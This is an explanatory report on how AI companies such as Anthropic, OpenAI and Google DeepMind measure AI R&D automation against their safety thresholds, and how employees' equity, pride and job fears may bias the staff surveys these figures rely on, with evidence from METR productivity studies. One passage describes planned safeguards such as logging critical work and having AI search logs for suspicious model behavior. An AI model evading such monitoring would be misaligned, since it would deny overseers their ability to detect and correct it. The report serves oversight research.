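# Employee self-interest and honest internal reporting of AI R&D automation

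## What do AI companies report about automating their own research, and who supplies the figures?

AI R&D automation is the use of AI to do parts of the work of building and improving AI systems. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides that work into generating and ranking research ideas, designing experiments (which involves writing and debugging a lot of code), running the experiments, and analyzing the results. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, three of the companies that build the most capable models, now use those models for a large share of this work. Governments and outside researchers want to know how large that share is, because AI that helps build better AI could speed up progress faster than safety research and regulation can keep up. Most of the evidence is held by the companies, and much of it is what their researchers say when asked.

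*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), whose many co-authors include staff of Anthropic and OpenAI, collects the companies' public statements. Anthropic reported that AI systems' share of its approved code rose from low single digits in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026, and that the share of R&D work its models completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. OpenAI and Google made vaguer statements. OpenAI described AI assistance in practically all parts of the company, and Google described it in almost all work that involves code, technical design or research ideas, "to different degrees depending on the task."

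These figures rest on different kinds of evidence. A company can count AI-written code from its own records, though code is only one product of research. A claim that a model finished a piece of work with only high-level supervision depends on someone's judgment of what counts as a piece of work and as supervision. For productivity, companies have often relied on asking their employees. In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed its engineers and researchers, who reported using the company's model Claude in 60% of their work and getting a 50% productivity boost from it.

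### Speed, value and progress

Uplift is the gain in a person's work from using AI. The term covers several quantities, including speed uplift (how much faster tasks get done) and value uplift (how much more the finished work is worth).

A researcher might spend 30 hours a week planning and interpreting experiments and 10 hours writing two small software tools, at five hours each. If an AI model cuts the time per tool to one hour, the same work takes 32 hours instead of 40, a speed uplift of 1.25x. But the researcher will probably keep working, and the eight spare hours are enough to build eight more tools. A week with ten tools in it would have taken 80 hours by hand, so the speed uplift on the new list of tasks is 2x. If the researcher spends the spare time sensibly, the value of the week's work grows by somewhere between 1.25x and 2x, and much closer to 1.25x if the extra tools are conveniences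 that nobody would have bothered to build before. When asked "how much more productive are you?", the researcher could truthfully give any of these figures.

Serial labor acceleration is a more demanding measure. It is the gain from having all staff work faster at everything, including meetings and thinking. A company with a serial labor acceleration of 4x gets as much from its AI models as it would if all its staff worked four times as fast without AI. This is a much stronger claim than saying that its engineers write code four times faster.

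The gap between the two comes from bottlenecks, and the arithmetic is short. Suppose half of a team's working time goes on tasks that AI speeds up 4x, while the rest of the work stays as slow as before. Ten days' work becomes 1.25 days of accelerated tasks plus 5 days of everything else, or 6.25 days in all. Ten divided by 6.25 is 1.6, so the whole goes 1.6x faster. In general, if AI speeds up a share *p* of the work by a factor *s*, then

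overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If *p* is one half, the total speedup cannot exceed 2x, even if the AI does its part instantly. For instant coding to produce a 4x overall speedup, a team would need to have been spending three quarters of its time on coding. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at the nonprofit evaluator METR, built a similar model to estimate uplift at Anthropic in 2026, in which non-coding work limits the gain from faster coding. Kwa noted that others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

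The formula is a sound way to check a claim about today, but it is a poor forecast because it holds the mix of work fixed. A company can move people to whichever step has become the slowest, and later models may take over that step too. Chan and colleagues read the indirect evidence as suggesting that hard-to-automate tasks need not stop a runaway acceleration if automation spreads fast enough, though they concede that nobody has good data on which tasks will stay hard.

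AI R&D acceleration measures how much faster AI progress goes because of automation, as a multiple of an earlier or AI-free pace. Even a real 1.6x productivity gain across an entire research staff would not by itself make progress 1.6x faster, because experiments need computing power, which faster researchers do not create, a training run can take three months or more, and each further advance tends to take more effort than the last. A footnote in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, states that doubling the rate of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. An earlier version of the policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress into one. After readers pointed out that this could also mean researcher productivity, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it meant progress in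 capabilities.

### What the companies have promised to do, and at what point

The distinction matters because companies promise in their safety policies to take further steps once AI reaches a certain level of ability or acceleration, called a capability threshold.

Anthropic's current threshold dates from version 3.4 of its policy, which took effect on July 8, 2026, and the company can meet it in two ways. The first is substitution, where its models could fully replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic takes to mean within a factor of five. The second is "dramatic acceleration," the factor-of-2 test. Anthropic must observe or expect progress in overall AI capabilities at twice the pace it would expect without significant AI contributions to R&D, and at twice the fastest pace it has seen without them over at least three model generations.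 It must also be plausible that automation, rather than more staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to bring still greater acceleration.

"Double" here means two years' progress in one. In the policy's example, computing power grows 3x and algorithms become 3x more efficient in a year, for a combined 9x. A year at double that rate would bring 9 times 9, or 81x.

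Crossing the threshold does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The company plans to complete ambitious security research projects, keep logs of all critical AI development work, and have AI search those logs for suspicious behavior by people or models. It also plans to test its models' alignment systematically, improve its own search for ways around its safeguards, and publish its findings subject to outside review. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by an AI governance research group, says the threshold commits Anthropic to pursuing the relevant goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Anthropic calls those goals public targets, not hard commitments. It recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, including security that could withstand well-resourced attackers, but says it cannot commit to them alone. Anthropic makes a firmer promise in one case. If it has clear evidence that no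 competitor is close behind, it promises to delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.

Once a model has crossed the threshold, Anthropic must also obtain a full external review of any significantly redacted report on that model. Below the threshold, such a review is mostly voluntary, although the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees that oversees the company, can ask for one. A low estimate of acceleration therefore postpones safeguards and can also postpone the review that would test the estimate.

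OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose second version appeared in April 2025, lists "AI Self-improvement" among the dangerous capabilities the company tracks. OpenAI (2026) confirmed in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach. A model reaches the "High" level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then have strong security controls in place. The "Critical" level means fully automated AI R&D. One sign of it would be a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. At that level, OpenAI promises to halt further development until it has worked out adequate safeguards. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet specified those safeguards.

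The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework defines an acceleration level and an automation level for AI research. A model reaches the acceleration level when its use has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates, though the framework sets no fixed multiple. It reaches the automation level when it could do all the work of any Google team that improves AI, at roughly comparable cost. At these levels, Google DeepMind recommends tighter protection against theft of the model and reviews the case for its safety before large-scale internal use.

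OpenAI's "High" level comes closest to something staff can judge for themselves. A researcher can tell from a week's experience whether a model helps as much as a good engineer would, but can't judge the pace of progress across a whole company that way.

### Why the companies came to lean on staff opinion

If a model fails automated tests made up of tasks that any junior researcher can finish, it cannot replace junior researchers. Once models pass nearly everything, the test is saturated and can no longer rule out replacement. Even a near-perfect score doesn't show that a model could do the job, because existing tests cover only some of it. Chan and colleagues note that benchmarks concentrate on software engineering and mostly leave out work such as coming up with research ideas and deciding which to pursue. They also question how directly benchmark scores translate into productivity in a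 real workplace.

In February 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold its policy then set for models that could fully automate entry-level research work. But it said that ruling this out was getting harder and took assessments "more subjective than we would like." With most of its tests of autonomous work saturated, the company relied primarily on a survey of 16 employees, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. The employees had worked with the model on real projects and had seen where it went wrong, which gave them evidence the tests lacked.

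The problem has not eased since. The full title of a November paper by METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure." Anthropic's newer factor-of-2 test concerns how fast capabilities are rising rather than what one model can do, and a company can in principle read that speed off a trend. But by the time a finished model scores above the trend, the research that went into that model is over. Earlier and softer signs of acceleration are therefore still useful, such as what researchers notice in their daily work. Chan and colleagues count staff surveys among the easiest measures for a company to start with, though they want companies to combine them with others.

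### From one researcher's impression to the public

An uplift figure starts as a researcher's impression, and at that point only the researcher can change it. Whoever runs the survey or interview then picks the respondents, words the question and decides how to summarize the answers. The question might ask about speed or value, and the comparison might be with the previous model or with no AI at all. If four people answer 1.3x, 1.5x, 2x and 8x, the mean is 3.2x and the median is 1.75x, which are both correct but leave very different impressions.

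Under Anthropic's published procedure, internal experts weigh the evidence and draft a risk report, the company's published argument about how dangerous its current models are. They decide how much weight to give a survey and how to convert personal uplift into an estimate of overall progress, a step that can matter more than the survey result. Colleagues and usually outside experts comment on the draft. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then make the final decision. The board and the Trust receive the report and the internal feedback afterward. Anthropic needs their explicit approval only if its case for going ahead depends heavily on the risks that other developers' models already pose. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the company's leadership decides.

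Anthropic can redact material before publication to comply with the law or to protect trade secrets, public safety or someone's privacy, but it must disclose that each redaction exists. At least 200 employees receive the unredacted version, so some of the researchers who contributed their impressions can see how the company used those impressions. Anthropic separately publishes a system card with each new model, describing tests of that model.

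In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic put the acceleration suggested by its leading indicators at "less than a factor of 2," according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026). METR, which had access to the private version, calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures. The public statement was true, but readers could not tell how close the figure was to 2. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low. It thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned toward thinking they had not.

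Anthropic could also redact non-public information from METR's work. It redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative in its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

Outside readers then had only the public version. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, was among them and concluded in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. METR had estimated a doubling in how fast the models were improving at well-specified tasks. The summary in the Associated Press story that Scripps News ran as *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) left out the limit to well-specified tasks and said that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a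 year earlier.

Five days later, on November 10, the company changed its answer. Anthropic announced in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for its planned sale of shares, that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress. A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, while calling the assessment uncertain. The two statements are compatible, since one concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But the announcement relies on the company's forecasts, and Zinner points out that Anthropic did not disclose which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when.

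## What does a researcher stand to gain or lose from a high or a low figure?

Researchers at AI companies have a personal stake in what they say about AI's effect on their work. Many own stock in the company whose model they are judging, and some may be describing a tool that could eventually replace them. Others worry about the technology and want their employer to be more careful. Nobody has measured how strongly these interests affect researchers' answers, but readers can often infer the direction of each effect.

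### Reasons to report a high figure

Money is the easiest stake to document, at least at Anthropic. The company was preparing to sell shares when it announced that it had met its threshold, and the sale went ahead nine days later, on November 19, at $83 a share. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that employees held about 1.8 billion stock options and more than 1.1 billion shares in other forms of equity pay. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a fixed price, which averaged $2.91 for these employees, so the average option was worth about $80 when the shares went on sale. *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) puts the combined equity of Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees at $232 billion, an average of about $44 million each.

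The typical employee has much less than that, because early staff own a large part of the total. Cameron cites estimates from the website Hill.com that nearly every employee became a millionaire on paper, that up to 2,800 hold more than $10 million, and that 600 early employees hold more than $100 million. If the estimates are right, an employee in the middle of the range has around $10 million. The shares closed at $97.17 on the first day of trading and $88.30 on the second, so a holding worth $10 million at the first close lost about $900,000 in a day.

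Anthropic's employees can sell their shares only in stages. Dina (2026), in *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’*, reported that they could sell 10% on the first day. According to MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026), further batches of shares, belonging to employees and other holders, become available for sale on December 15 and on three dates in January and early February. Another 1.7 billion shares follow after Anthropic publishes its results for 2026, and the releases continue over the next year. Most of the employees' wealth will therefore depend on the share price for months, and during that time Anthropic is likely to ask some of them about new models.

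It is less clear whether a high figure for AI R&D automation helps the share price. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the company's share filing as saying that its core business plan is "closing the loop," or using AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if that plan fails. An investor who accepts the plan would welcome evidence that Claude speeds up research. But a high figure can also bring new safeguards, political attention or a delayed release, which investors may dislike. Shortly before the share sale, Anthropic said it had met its threshold, and it still raised a record $81.3 billion. The announcement evidently didn't scare buyers away, though one sale can't show whether it attracted any. Equity probably pushes staff toward a high answer when they are asked how useful the model is, but the direction of its effect is much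 less certain when they are asked whether the company has crossed a threshold.

The financial incentive also differs between companies. *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026) reports that OpenAI has postponed its own listing, probably until 2027. OpenAI's staff have no daily share price to watch, but the company's reputation will matter when it lists. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, which also earns money from advertising and cloud computing, so a report about automated AI research should have less effect on the value of its employees' shares.

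Even at Anthropic, an ordinary respondent can barely move the share price by exaggerating, so owning shares gives them little reason to lie. If 130 people answer a survey and one of them says 3x instead of 2x, the mean rises by less than 0.01x. The people who choose the question or write up the result have much more influence on the figure, and so more reason to slant it. Equity could still affect an ordinary respondent's opinion, because people don't calculate their effect on the share price before deciding what they think of their employer's product.

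Prestige and career prospects also give researchers a reason to report a high figure. A company that seems to be getting ahead of its competitors finds it easier to recruit, and its researchers gain some standing from working there. Being good with AI can also help a researcher's career. Platformer's *The AI productivity paradox* cites a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers, in which 58% of daily AI users said that using AI had made their jobs more secure and 52% linked it to higher pay. They may have been wrong about the cause, but someone who believes that AI skills lead to higher pay has a reason to appear skilled. Some employers also set targets for AI use, which makes it awkward for employees to say that AI doesn't help them much.

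Pride can also bias researchers, even those who own no stock. Some of the people who judge a new model have spent much of the previous year building it, and few people are neutral about something they have spent a year making.

Staff who fear a catastrophe may want a high figure because it could trigger safeguards, bring in outside reviewers or persuade a government to act. If such a researcher thinks the true figure is between 1.5x and 2x, 2x may look like the responsible answer, since underestimating the danger seems worse than overestimating it. Erring high is defensible when deciding when to take precautions, but it biases the estimate. A researcher with the same fears who expects news of rapid automation to make competitors hurry might not round up, and could prefer the company to say less.

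### Reasons to report a low figure

A researcher who says that a model is close to meeting the substitution test in Anthropic's threshold is also saying that the company may soon not need them. Chan and colleagues say that automation could reduce the number of human researchers. In the extreme case, a handful of people could end up making the decisions about dangerous capabilities. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies track the number of researchers they employ, which is relatively easy to measure.

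Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reported that, early in its expansion, Anthropic had grown from 85 employees to 300 within a year, while OpenAI had grown from 375 to 770. By September 2026, Anthropic's workforce was nearly 18 times as large as it was at the time of that report. These figures give no sign that AI had already put the company's staff out of work, but they cover all employees, including salespeople and lawyers, so the number of researchers could have followed a different path. Past growth is also weak evidence about later hiring, because a company may hire more researchers while AI makes each of them more valuable, and stop when AI can do the work without them.

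Researchers could lose bargaining power well before they lose their jobs. Experienced AI researchers are scarce, so they can demand high pay and threaten to leave if they dislike what the company is doing. That threat would worry an employer less if its models could take over their projects. Anthropic's staff also have some formal influence. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes a special class of stock that gives employees other than the founders votes on certain limited matters but has no financial value. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust. A researcher who values this influence, or a good salary, has a motive to believe that researchers are hard to replace. Workers in other industries sometimes hold back output because producing more would raise their targets or cut their pay later, which economists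 call the ratchet effect.

A survey of 5,000 white-collar workers by the AI consulting firm Section, described in Platformer, found a pattern that fits the fear of replacement but has other explanations. Two thirds of rank-and-file employees said AI saved them two hours a week or less, while more than 40% of executives said it saved them over eight hours. Platformer suggests that managers benefit from feeling productive with AI, whereas workers suspect they are helping to replace themselves. Molly Kinder, who studies AI and labor at the Brookings Institution, told Platformer that such a difference in motivation could produce a real difference in productivity. In that case, the workers who feared AI would be reporting their small gains accurately.

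Executives may also report saving more time than staff because they actually do. An executive can use AI to write a document in ten minutes and send it to a subordinate who spends an hour correcting it. If both answer truthfully, the executive will report saving time and the subordinate will report losing it. Platformer cites a study by the software company Workday in which reviewing AI output used up much of the time employees said they had saved. The difference between executives' and staff's answers is therefore a poor measure of how much fear distorts them.

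Pride in their own skill can lead researchers to report a low figure. When a researcher and a model produce a good result together, any credit given to the model seems to leave less for the researcher. Admitting that the model had the best idea in the project is harder than admitting that it types faster, so pride should lower reported value uplift more than reported speed uplift. But some researchers take pride in how well they direct a team of AI agents, and they would take a high figure as a compliment.

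The last reason to report a low figure is that crossing a threshold brings extra safeguards and outside review, which could delay a release. Dina reported that Anthropic's revenue rose about 1,300% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier. Its quarter-over-quarter growth then fell from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes the slowdown partly to a period when Anthropic's models compared less well with others. If customers move that quickly to whoever has the better model, a few weeks' delay could lose a company a lot of revenue. OpenAI's "Critical" level calls for a halt in development, which would cost even more.

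Most researchers wouldn't personally bear much of that cost. Managers responsible for a release would feel it more directly, and they are also closer to the final judgment. The pressure should be greatest when the estimate is near the threshold, as it was in August, when METR's figure for AI R&D acceleration at Anthropic was 1.97. An adjustment too small for a reader to notice could then change the outcome.

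Whether these incentives push a researcher's answer up or down depends on the question. A researcher might report that a model makes them three times as fast and also insist that it could not replace a junior colleague. The first answer makes the product look good, while the second protects jobs and makes the threshold seem further away. Both can easily be true, just as a power drill can make a carpenter much faster without being able to build a cabinet, so a convenient answer is not by itself evidence of bias.

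### How a stake turns into a wrong answer

The simplest way for self-interest to distort the figure is for a researcher to lie, for example by writing 2x when they believe it is 1.5x. To show this, an investigator would need evidence of what the researcher believed, such as a private message written the same day. No such evidence is public for the staff surveys at AI companies.

A researcher who engages in motivated reasoning sincerely reaches the conclusion that suits their interests. Psychologists and economists have studied this in experiments that give people the same facts but different stakes. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) describes some of the best known. Participants all read the same file from a real Texas lawsuit, in which an injured motorcyclist sued a driver for $100,000. The experimenters randomly assigned each participant to be the plaintiff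 or the defendant, and had the two sides negotiate a settlement for real money. Before negotiating, participants privately guessed what the judge had awarded and could earn a bonus for accuracy. The plaintiffs' guesses were on average about $14,500 higher than the defendants'.

In another version of the experiment, some participants learned which side they were on only after reading the file. Of those pairs, 6% failed to reach a settlement, compared with 28% of the pairs who knew their roles from the start. This suggests that much of the bias enters while people are taking in the evidence, when they notice what helps their side and argue with what doesn't, and that it is too late to correct for it by the time they answer a question. A lab researcher is like the participants who knew their side from the start, because Anthropic's staff already know who employs them when they begin using Claude.

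Warning participants about the bias did little to reduce it. Those who read about it expected to find it in their opponents and didn't correct their own guesses. Having participants write down the weaknesses in their own case worked better.

People can also skew an estimate through their choice of comparison. In *Choosing the Wrong Pond* (1996), Babcock, Wang and Loewenstein asked the presidents of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania to name districts comparable to their own. On average, teachers earned more in the districts the unions named than in those the boards named. Each list could be reasonable on its own. A researcher estimating uplift has at least as much freedom, since they must imagine how the same week would have gone without AI.

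The closest analogy to a staff survey may be auditing, because an auditor gives a supposedly independent opinion of a client who pays the bill. *Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) describes an experiment in which participants estimated the value of a fictional company, some as the seller's auditor and others as a potential buyer's auditor. The seller's auditors publicly gave higher valuations. The experimenters then asked for private estimates and paid participants according to how close they came to the judgment of impartial experts. The private estimates of the seller's auditors were still about 30% higher than those of the buyer's auditors.

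*Conflict of Interest and the Intrusion of Bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) concludes that participants mostly believed their own biased valuations and were not just telling clients what they wanted to hear, because the difference did not disappear when they could earn money by being accurate in private. The 2002 article also describes a test in which 139 working auditors were about 30% more likely to approve a company's accounts when they imagined working for that company than when they imagined working for an outside investor.

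These experiments make it plausible that honest researchers with large shareholdings would overrate a model. They don't show by how much, because the participants spent about an hour on an unfamiliar case, while lab researchers use the models every day and sometimes find out that they were wrong. But researchers never see how the same week would have gone without AI, so daily experience may be slow to correct their beliefs about how much it helps.

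Silence is a third way self-interest can distort reporting. An employee who thinks the official figure is wrong may decide that a dispute with colleagues isn't worth it, or may skip the survey. Owning stock could make speaking up less attractive. The company then hears from fewer people who disagree, even though nobody has made a false statement.

A survey's results can also be skewed by who joins the company, who stays and who receives the questions. People who expect AI to transform research are more likely to take a job at an AI company. Doubters may leave, and so may people who think the company is reckless, which would remove some of the pressure to sound an alarm. The people running the survey may then choose heavy users of a model because those users know it best, but many of them use it heavily because it suits their work.

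Who answers a survey can bias the result even if every answer is accurate. Suppose a company has 100 researchers. AI makes half of them 1.8x as fast and the other half 1.2x as fast, so the true average is 1.5x. If 40 of the people with large gains respond and only 20 of the others do, the average answer is 1.6x, and checking whether those 60 people were honest would not reveal the error.

### What the pushes do to an average

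A small model shows how opposing stakes combine. Let *U* be a researcher's true estimate of their speed uplift and *R* the figure they report. Let *b* be the sum of all the pushes, positive if they favor a high figure on balance and negative if they favor a low one. Let *c* be the cost of straying from the truth, which includes a bad conscience and the risk of looking foolish. The researcher chooses the *R* that makes this expression as large as possible:

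*bR* − *c*(*R* − *U*)²

The first term is the benefit of a higher figure. The second is the cost of misreporting, which grows with the square of the error, so a small exaggeration is cheap and a large one is expensive. At the best choice of *R*, a tiny further increase brings exactly as much benefit as cost. That gives *b* = 2*c*(*R* − *U*), and therefore

*R* = *U* + *b*/(2*c*)

Suppose a researcher's true estimate is 1.5x and *c* is 1. Equity and pride push the report upward with a strength of 0.6, and fear for the job pushes it downward with a strength of 0.4. The net upward push is 0.2, half of which is 0.1, so the researcher reports 1.6x. These numbers are invented because nobody has measured the real ones, but the formula behaves the same way with other values. If the two pushes were equally strong, the report would be accurate even if both were large. If the penalty for a mistake,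 *c*, doubled, perhaps because someone was going to check the answer against work records, the error would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. A vague question makes *c* smaller and the error larger, because a generous answer is hard to call wrong when "productivity" could mean several things.

The formula can describe motivated reasoning just as well as calculated lying. For motivated reasoning, *c* is the difficulty of believing something the evidence doesn't support. The formula leaves out silence and selection, which change whose answers the company gets.

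Suppose a company surveys many such researchers. Each has the same true estimate and the same net push, but their answers also vary at random, with a standard deviation of 0.4. With 16 respondents, the number Anthropic surveyed about Claude Opus 4.6, the random error in the average is typically 0.4 divided by the square root of 16, or 0.1. With 130 respondents, it falls to about 0.035. The shared bias, which pushes everyone's answer the same way, is 0.1 in both cases.

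The larger survey is still better, since its total error is typically about 0.11 instead of 0.14. But it can give a reader good statistical grounds for rejecting the true figure of 1.5x. With 16 respondents, the usual 95% range around an average of 1.6x is roughly 1.4x to 1.8x, which includes the true figure. With 130, the range is about 1.53x to 1.67x, which excludes it.

Incentives to report a high or low figure differ from person to person. A founder's friend with $100 million in stock and a new hire with student debt won't be biased in the same way, and some of these differences cancel out in a large group. The average bias remains, and surveying more people from the same company won't remove it, because they mostly own the same stock and work on the same product.

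### Do rich researchers have anything to fear?

One could object that researchers at a company like Anthropic have no real incentive to report a low figure. A person with $10 million doesn't need the next paycheck, and a well-known AI researcher can find another job within weeks. Fear of automation may barely affect these researchers' answers, even if it seriously affects a call center worker's.

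Researchers who are wealthy enough not to mind losing their jobs have no need to conceal automation to protect them, but that isn't a good reason to trust their figures. If most of their wealth is stock in their employer, equity becomes the larger influence on what they report, and it pushes them to exaggerate. In the model, fear of job loss is the only restraint on exaggeration. Removing it raises the net push from 0.2 to 0.6 and the reported figure from 1.6x to 1.8x, which is further from the truth.

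That reply assumes that people with $10 million still care a lot about the next million, and some surely don't. If wealth halved both pushes, to 0.3 and 0.2, the researcher would report 1.55x, which is more accurate than the figure we started with. The value of the company should also matter less to staff as they sell their shares and buy other things. So the effect of wealth depends on which motive it weakens more, and we can't tell that from the size of a person's fortune.

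These researchers are also less safe than the objection implies. Being able to move to a rival protects someone from a bad manager or a failing company, but much less from a technology that rivals are also adopting, because the researcher's skills would lose value everywhere. Companies usually grant equity that employees earn over several years, and those who lose their jobs early may forfeit the rest. The higher the share price, the more they stand to lose. Recent hires have had less time to earn any equity. Even people who never need to work again may hate the thought that a model can do what they spent 15 years learning to do.

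When long-serving Anthropic staff are asked how much Claude helps them, equity and pride in the product seem likely to outweigh fear of losing their jobs. The case is weaker for junior staff, and weaker still for questions about replacement or thresholds. A survey could partly test this by comparing people who do similar work but own very different amounts of stock. However, the people with the most stock tend to have been there longest, so they may give higher figures because they own more stock or because they have had more practice in getting good work out of the models.

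## How far off are researchers' own estimates, and is self-interest the reason?

Comparing employees who own more stock with those who own less could show that their answers differ, but not whose answers are wrong. Finding that out requires measuring how much AI changes the same employees' work. METR knows of only one study, its own, that collected both an estimate and a measurement of the same quantity from the same people.

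### What METR found when it timed the work

In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who had worked on their projects for five years on average. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI on each task. Because the developers chose their tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't seem more productive just by using AI to do many extra small jobs. They completed 246 tasks, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When they could use AI, they mostly used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI.

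The developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterward they thought it had cut it by 20%. The tasks actually took 19% longer with AI. The developers therefore believed their speed uplift was 1.25x when it was 0.84x, so their estimate was about 1.5 times the actual figure. The measurement is imprecise because only 16 people took part, and the 95% range for the slowdown runs from 2% to 39%. But even if the slowdown was only 2%, the developers were wrong to think AI had sped them up.

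The researchers labeled 143 hours of screen recordings to see how developers spent their time. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting for output, reviewing it, or doing nothing visible. They accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. One developer wasted at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the changes and doing it by hand.

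The developers could still tell which tasks suited AI, though they misjudged how much it helped overall. Tasks they expected to take longer usually did, and AI did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. The 19% figure comes from the times they wrote down for each task, some of which the researchers checked against the recordings. To record a time, developers only had to remember it, but to estimate AI's effect they also had to imagine doing the same work without it.

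Self-interest is an unlikely explanation for this error. METR paid the developers $150 an hour regardless of what they said about AI, and the developers were judging other companies' products. Becker and colleagues also asked outsiders to predict the result, and offered them up to $50, or in some cases $100, for accurate predictions. The 34 economists, mostly academics, predicted that AI would cut the time by 39%. The 54 machine learning experts, some of whom worked at leading AI companies, predicted 38%. If a professional stake in AI had been the main source of the optimism, the machine learning experts should have been more optimistic than the economists.

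The slowdown applies to early-2025 tools in large, mature projects whose developers already knew the code well. Becker and colleagues warned against extending it to small or unfamiliar projects, or to later models.

### Why the newer measurement failed

METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time the raw results pointed toward a speedup. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (range 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (range 15% less to 9% more). METR (2026) published these results in February and explained why readers should not rely on them.

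The main problem was that developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part because the coin flip would rule out AI on half their tasks. Among those who did join, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them by hand. One developer admitted to avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. Leaving out even one such task can change the result a lot. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI makes no difference, plus that one. The whole list takes 38 hours without AI and 20 with it. If the developer leaves out the tenth task, the experiment will show no effect.

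METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with the inconvenience. Some developers now ran several AI agents at once and worked on something unrelated while they waited, so they found it hard to say how long any one task had taken. One developer completed none of the tasks that the coin flip had assigned to be done without AI. METR concluded that the true speedup was probably larger than its raw figures.

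A reanalysis of the same data supports that view. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 6% speedup across the whole sample and 12% on the tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. If the gains were larger where developers expected them, the tasks they held back would probably have raised the average. No reanalysis can show by how much, because nobody did those tasks under experimental conditions.

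The error in people's own estimates has been measured for early 2025, but there is no reliable measurement for 2026. The error may have shrunk as the tools improved, or people who now get real gains may still overestimate them.

### Asking 349 people instead

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers, academics and founders. The median respondent reported a speed uplift of 3x. METR asked about value uplift in three ways and got medians between 1.4x and 2x. It had expected value uplift to be lower than speed uplift, because people spend some of the time they save on less important work.

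One version asked how many months the respondent would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, the team would have to hire to replace the respondent. The third asked what fraction of the value the respondent would have produced without AI. Answers to the first and third should match, since someone who would need two months without AI to match one month's work would produce half as much per month. They didn't match, which surprised METR. Respondents had nothing to gain by contradicting themselves, so at least part of the inaccuracy must come from how hard the question is.

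METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of AI's value of any group. They may have learned from the 2025 trial that people overrate AI's help, and made their estimates more accurate. They may also have overcorrected, or they may do work that AI helps with less, or be less free to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR leans weakly toward the first explanation. It didn't list self-interest, but its staff have a stake too, because a low figure agrees with their employer's best-known finding. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

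METR then examined the seven most extreme respondents, who had given at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. METR could see public work that two of them had made with AI, and was confident that both had overstated the change in value. Two others described AI abilities that METR found somewhat hard to believe. One did seem to have AI agents doing an impressive amount of productive work, though METR thought this was better described as an increase in speed or quantity than in value. The last two had said too little to judge. METR relied on informed judgment rather than measurement, and some valuable work may not be public. The check also provides little evidence about the typical respondent, since removing seven people from a sample of 349 barely changes the median.

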